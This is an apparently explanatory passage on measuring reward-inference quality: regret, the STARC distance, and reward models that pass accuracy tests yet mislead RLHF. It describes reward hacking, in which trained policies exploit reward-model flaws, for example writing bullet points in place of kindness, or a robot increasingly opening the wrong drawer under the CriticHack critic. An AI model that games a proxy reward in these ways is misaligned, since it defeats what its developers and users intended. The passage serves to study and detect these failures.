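Predictions of behavior test the planner and the reward together, so accurate predictions do not show that the reward is right, as Shah and colleagues' simulations showed. A test in new circumstances, such as watching the student a week before the exam as well as the evening before, is more informative if researchers keep the planner fixed. Software that refits the planner for each situation can explain whatever the student does without changing the reward.

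In a simulation, researchers know the true reward and can measure regret, which is how much of it a person loses when a machine acts on the inferred reward. If J(π) is the average true reward that a policy earns, then

regret = J(best policy for the true reward) − J(policy trained on the inferred reward)

Suppose tea, coffee and water are worth 2, 1 and 0 to someone, but a drinks machine infers values of 2, 0 and 1. While tea is available, the machine serves it and the regret is zero. When the tea runs out, the machine serves water instead of coffee, and the regret is 1, the highest possible with only those two drinks left. Low regret in one situation therefore doesn't guarantee low regret in another.

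Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out two more drawbacks. Training a policy for every inferred reward is expensive, and a bad result may come from the training instead of the reward. Measuring accuracy on a fixed set of examples avoids this, but optimizing the reward then leads to situations outside that set. They propose measuring the distance between the true and inferred rewards directly, in three steps:

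1. Remove differences that can't change how the reward ranks policies. One example is a bonus for each step toward a door that the person has to pay back when they step away.
2. Divide each reward function by its overall size, so that scale doesn't matter.
3. Measure the distance between the results.

For a single choice of drink, one can do this by subtracting the average of the three rewards, dividing by the length of the resulting list of numbers, and taking the ordinary distance. With true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, this gives:

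| Inferred rewards for tea, coffee, water | Distance without the first two steps | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 20, 10 | 35.3 | 0 |
| 2, 0, 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

The ordinary distance is largest for the rewards that rank the drinks correctly. The STARC distance is zero for these rewards and reaches its maximum of 2 for rewards that reverse the order.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this distance limits regret. If the inferred reward ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

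J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × (highest J − lowest J) × distance

where U is a constant. They also prove a matching lower bound, so a large distance means that some change of policy would look like an improvement but do substantial harm. The distance depends on what actions lead to, so researchers should calculate it for the environment where they will use the reward.

In small random environments with 49,152 pairs of reward functions, the correlation between this distance and regret was 0.86, compared with 0.78 for each of two older measures. The estimates were less accurate for a simulated robot arm. A reward that ranked all policies correctly had an estimated distance of 0.90 from the true reward, when it should have been 0, and the opposite of the true reward had an estimated distance of 1.71. The estimates put all the tested rewards in the expected order, but a single value would not have shown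 whether a reward was safe to use. Calculating the distance also requires the true reward, so researchers can use it to compare inference methods in simulations but not to check what software has inferred about a real person.

### Reward models that pass their tests and fail in training

Developers of language models face this problem when they train a policy on a reward model. The reward model's score almost always rises during training, but people's true satisfaction may rise at first and then fall. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes a way to study this using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. Researchers train a smaller reward model on the gold model's preferences and can then see when the two models' scores diverge. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) adds that comparing average scores misses errors among the highest-scoring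 answers, which affect training most.

Before using a reward model to train a policy, developers usually test its accuracy, meaning how often it prefers the answer that people or other checks have marked as better. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive relation between accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, built mostly from new questions by real users, in which the reward model usually has to pick the one correct answer out of four.

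Malik and colleagues had a language model write 16 answers to each question, then used each of 113 reward models to choose the answer with the highest reward. The quality of the chosen answers had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' scores on this test. The scores were a less reliable guide when the researchers used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, which can move a policy much further from its original answers. Reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good policies, while some top scorers gave poor ones, particularly if they had started from a different base model than the policy. The researchers conclude that good accuracy is necessary but not sufficient.

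One reason is that the test and the training use different answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that training applies the reward model only to the training prompts and the policy's own answers, so accuracy on other examples may mislead. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 was negatively correlated with the improvement from training. Accuracy on prompts from the training set predicted the improvement much better.

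A reward model can also pick the right answer for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user upset about a failed presentation. The reward model prefers the kinder of two replies, but the reason it gives is that the reply has bullet points. A policy trained on such judgments might learn to write bullet points instead of being kind.

Two reward models that write out their reasons, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point on each of three tests. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse even as its reward rose. On one test, 40% of Qwen3-14B's correct choices came with unsound reasons, compared with 59% for RRM-32B.

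Lai and colleagues found that the accuracy of reward models had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the trained policy. When they counted a choice as correct only if the reason given for it was also sound, the correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96. This is promising, but it comes from a small set of reward models, several of which the researchers trained themselves. Another AI model wrote most of the reference reasons and judged whether the explanations matched them. The written reason also may not be what produced the choice.

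### When success and failure rise together

A policy that gets better at its task may still be learning something its developers don't want. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers. The reward came from Robometer, a model that uses eight images of an attempt to estimate the probability that it succeeded.

Robometer was barely better than chance at telling successes from attempts in which the robot opened the wrong drawer. It scored the success higher only 54% of the time. Across all failures, a random success scored higher than a random failure 85% of the time. This figure was higher because most failures were attempts that achieved little, which Robometer easily distinguished from successes. Of the robot's first attempts, 17.2% succeeded, 14.1% opened the wrong drawer, and the rest failed in other ways. These figures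 imply that a success outscored one of these other failures about 91% of the time.

After training on Robometer's scores, the robot's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer also rose by 10.9 points. When the researchers trained it on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. Robometer's scores therefore caused the increase in wrong-drawer failures.

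The earlier formula for training language models, which multiplies each outcome's probability by exp(r/λ), explains how this can happen even if successes score highest. Suppose successes score 0.6, wrong-drawer failures 0.55 and other failures 0.1, and λ is 0.5:

| Outcome | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 20% | 35% |
| Wrong drawer | 15% | 24% |
| Other failure | 65% | 42% |

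Both successes and wrong-drawer failures become more common because both score far above the ordinary failures they replace.

The same pattern appeared on a physical robot. In 120 trials with each kind of policy, the original opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time, the one trained on Robometer 24.2%, and the one trained on the simulator's record 10.0%. The success rate was higher after either kind of training.

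Luo and colleagues turned this explanation into a check that developers can run before training. They record the initial policy's attempts, sort them by outcome, and see whether a bad outcome scores higher than the outcomes it could replace. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube but sometimes stacked a decoy. The check predicted that training would increase this mistake in one of three cube arrangements. The rate rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement, and the mistake disappeared in the other two. The check's predictions were correct in all nine of their studies.

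They also repaired the reward. Before scoring an attempt, software redraws the images to put every object the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place, so opening the wrong drawer no longer looks like progress. With this change, success in the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. The repair assumes that the instruction names everything the robot should move. If a cup were blocking the drawer, the robot would get no credit for moving it out of the way. The check can flag only the kinds of failure that someone has thought to separate from other failures.
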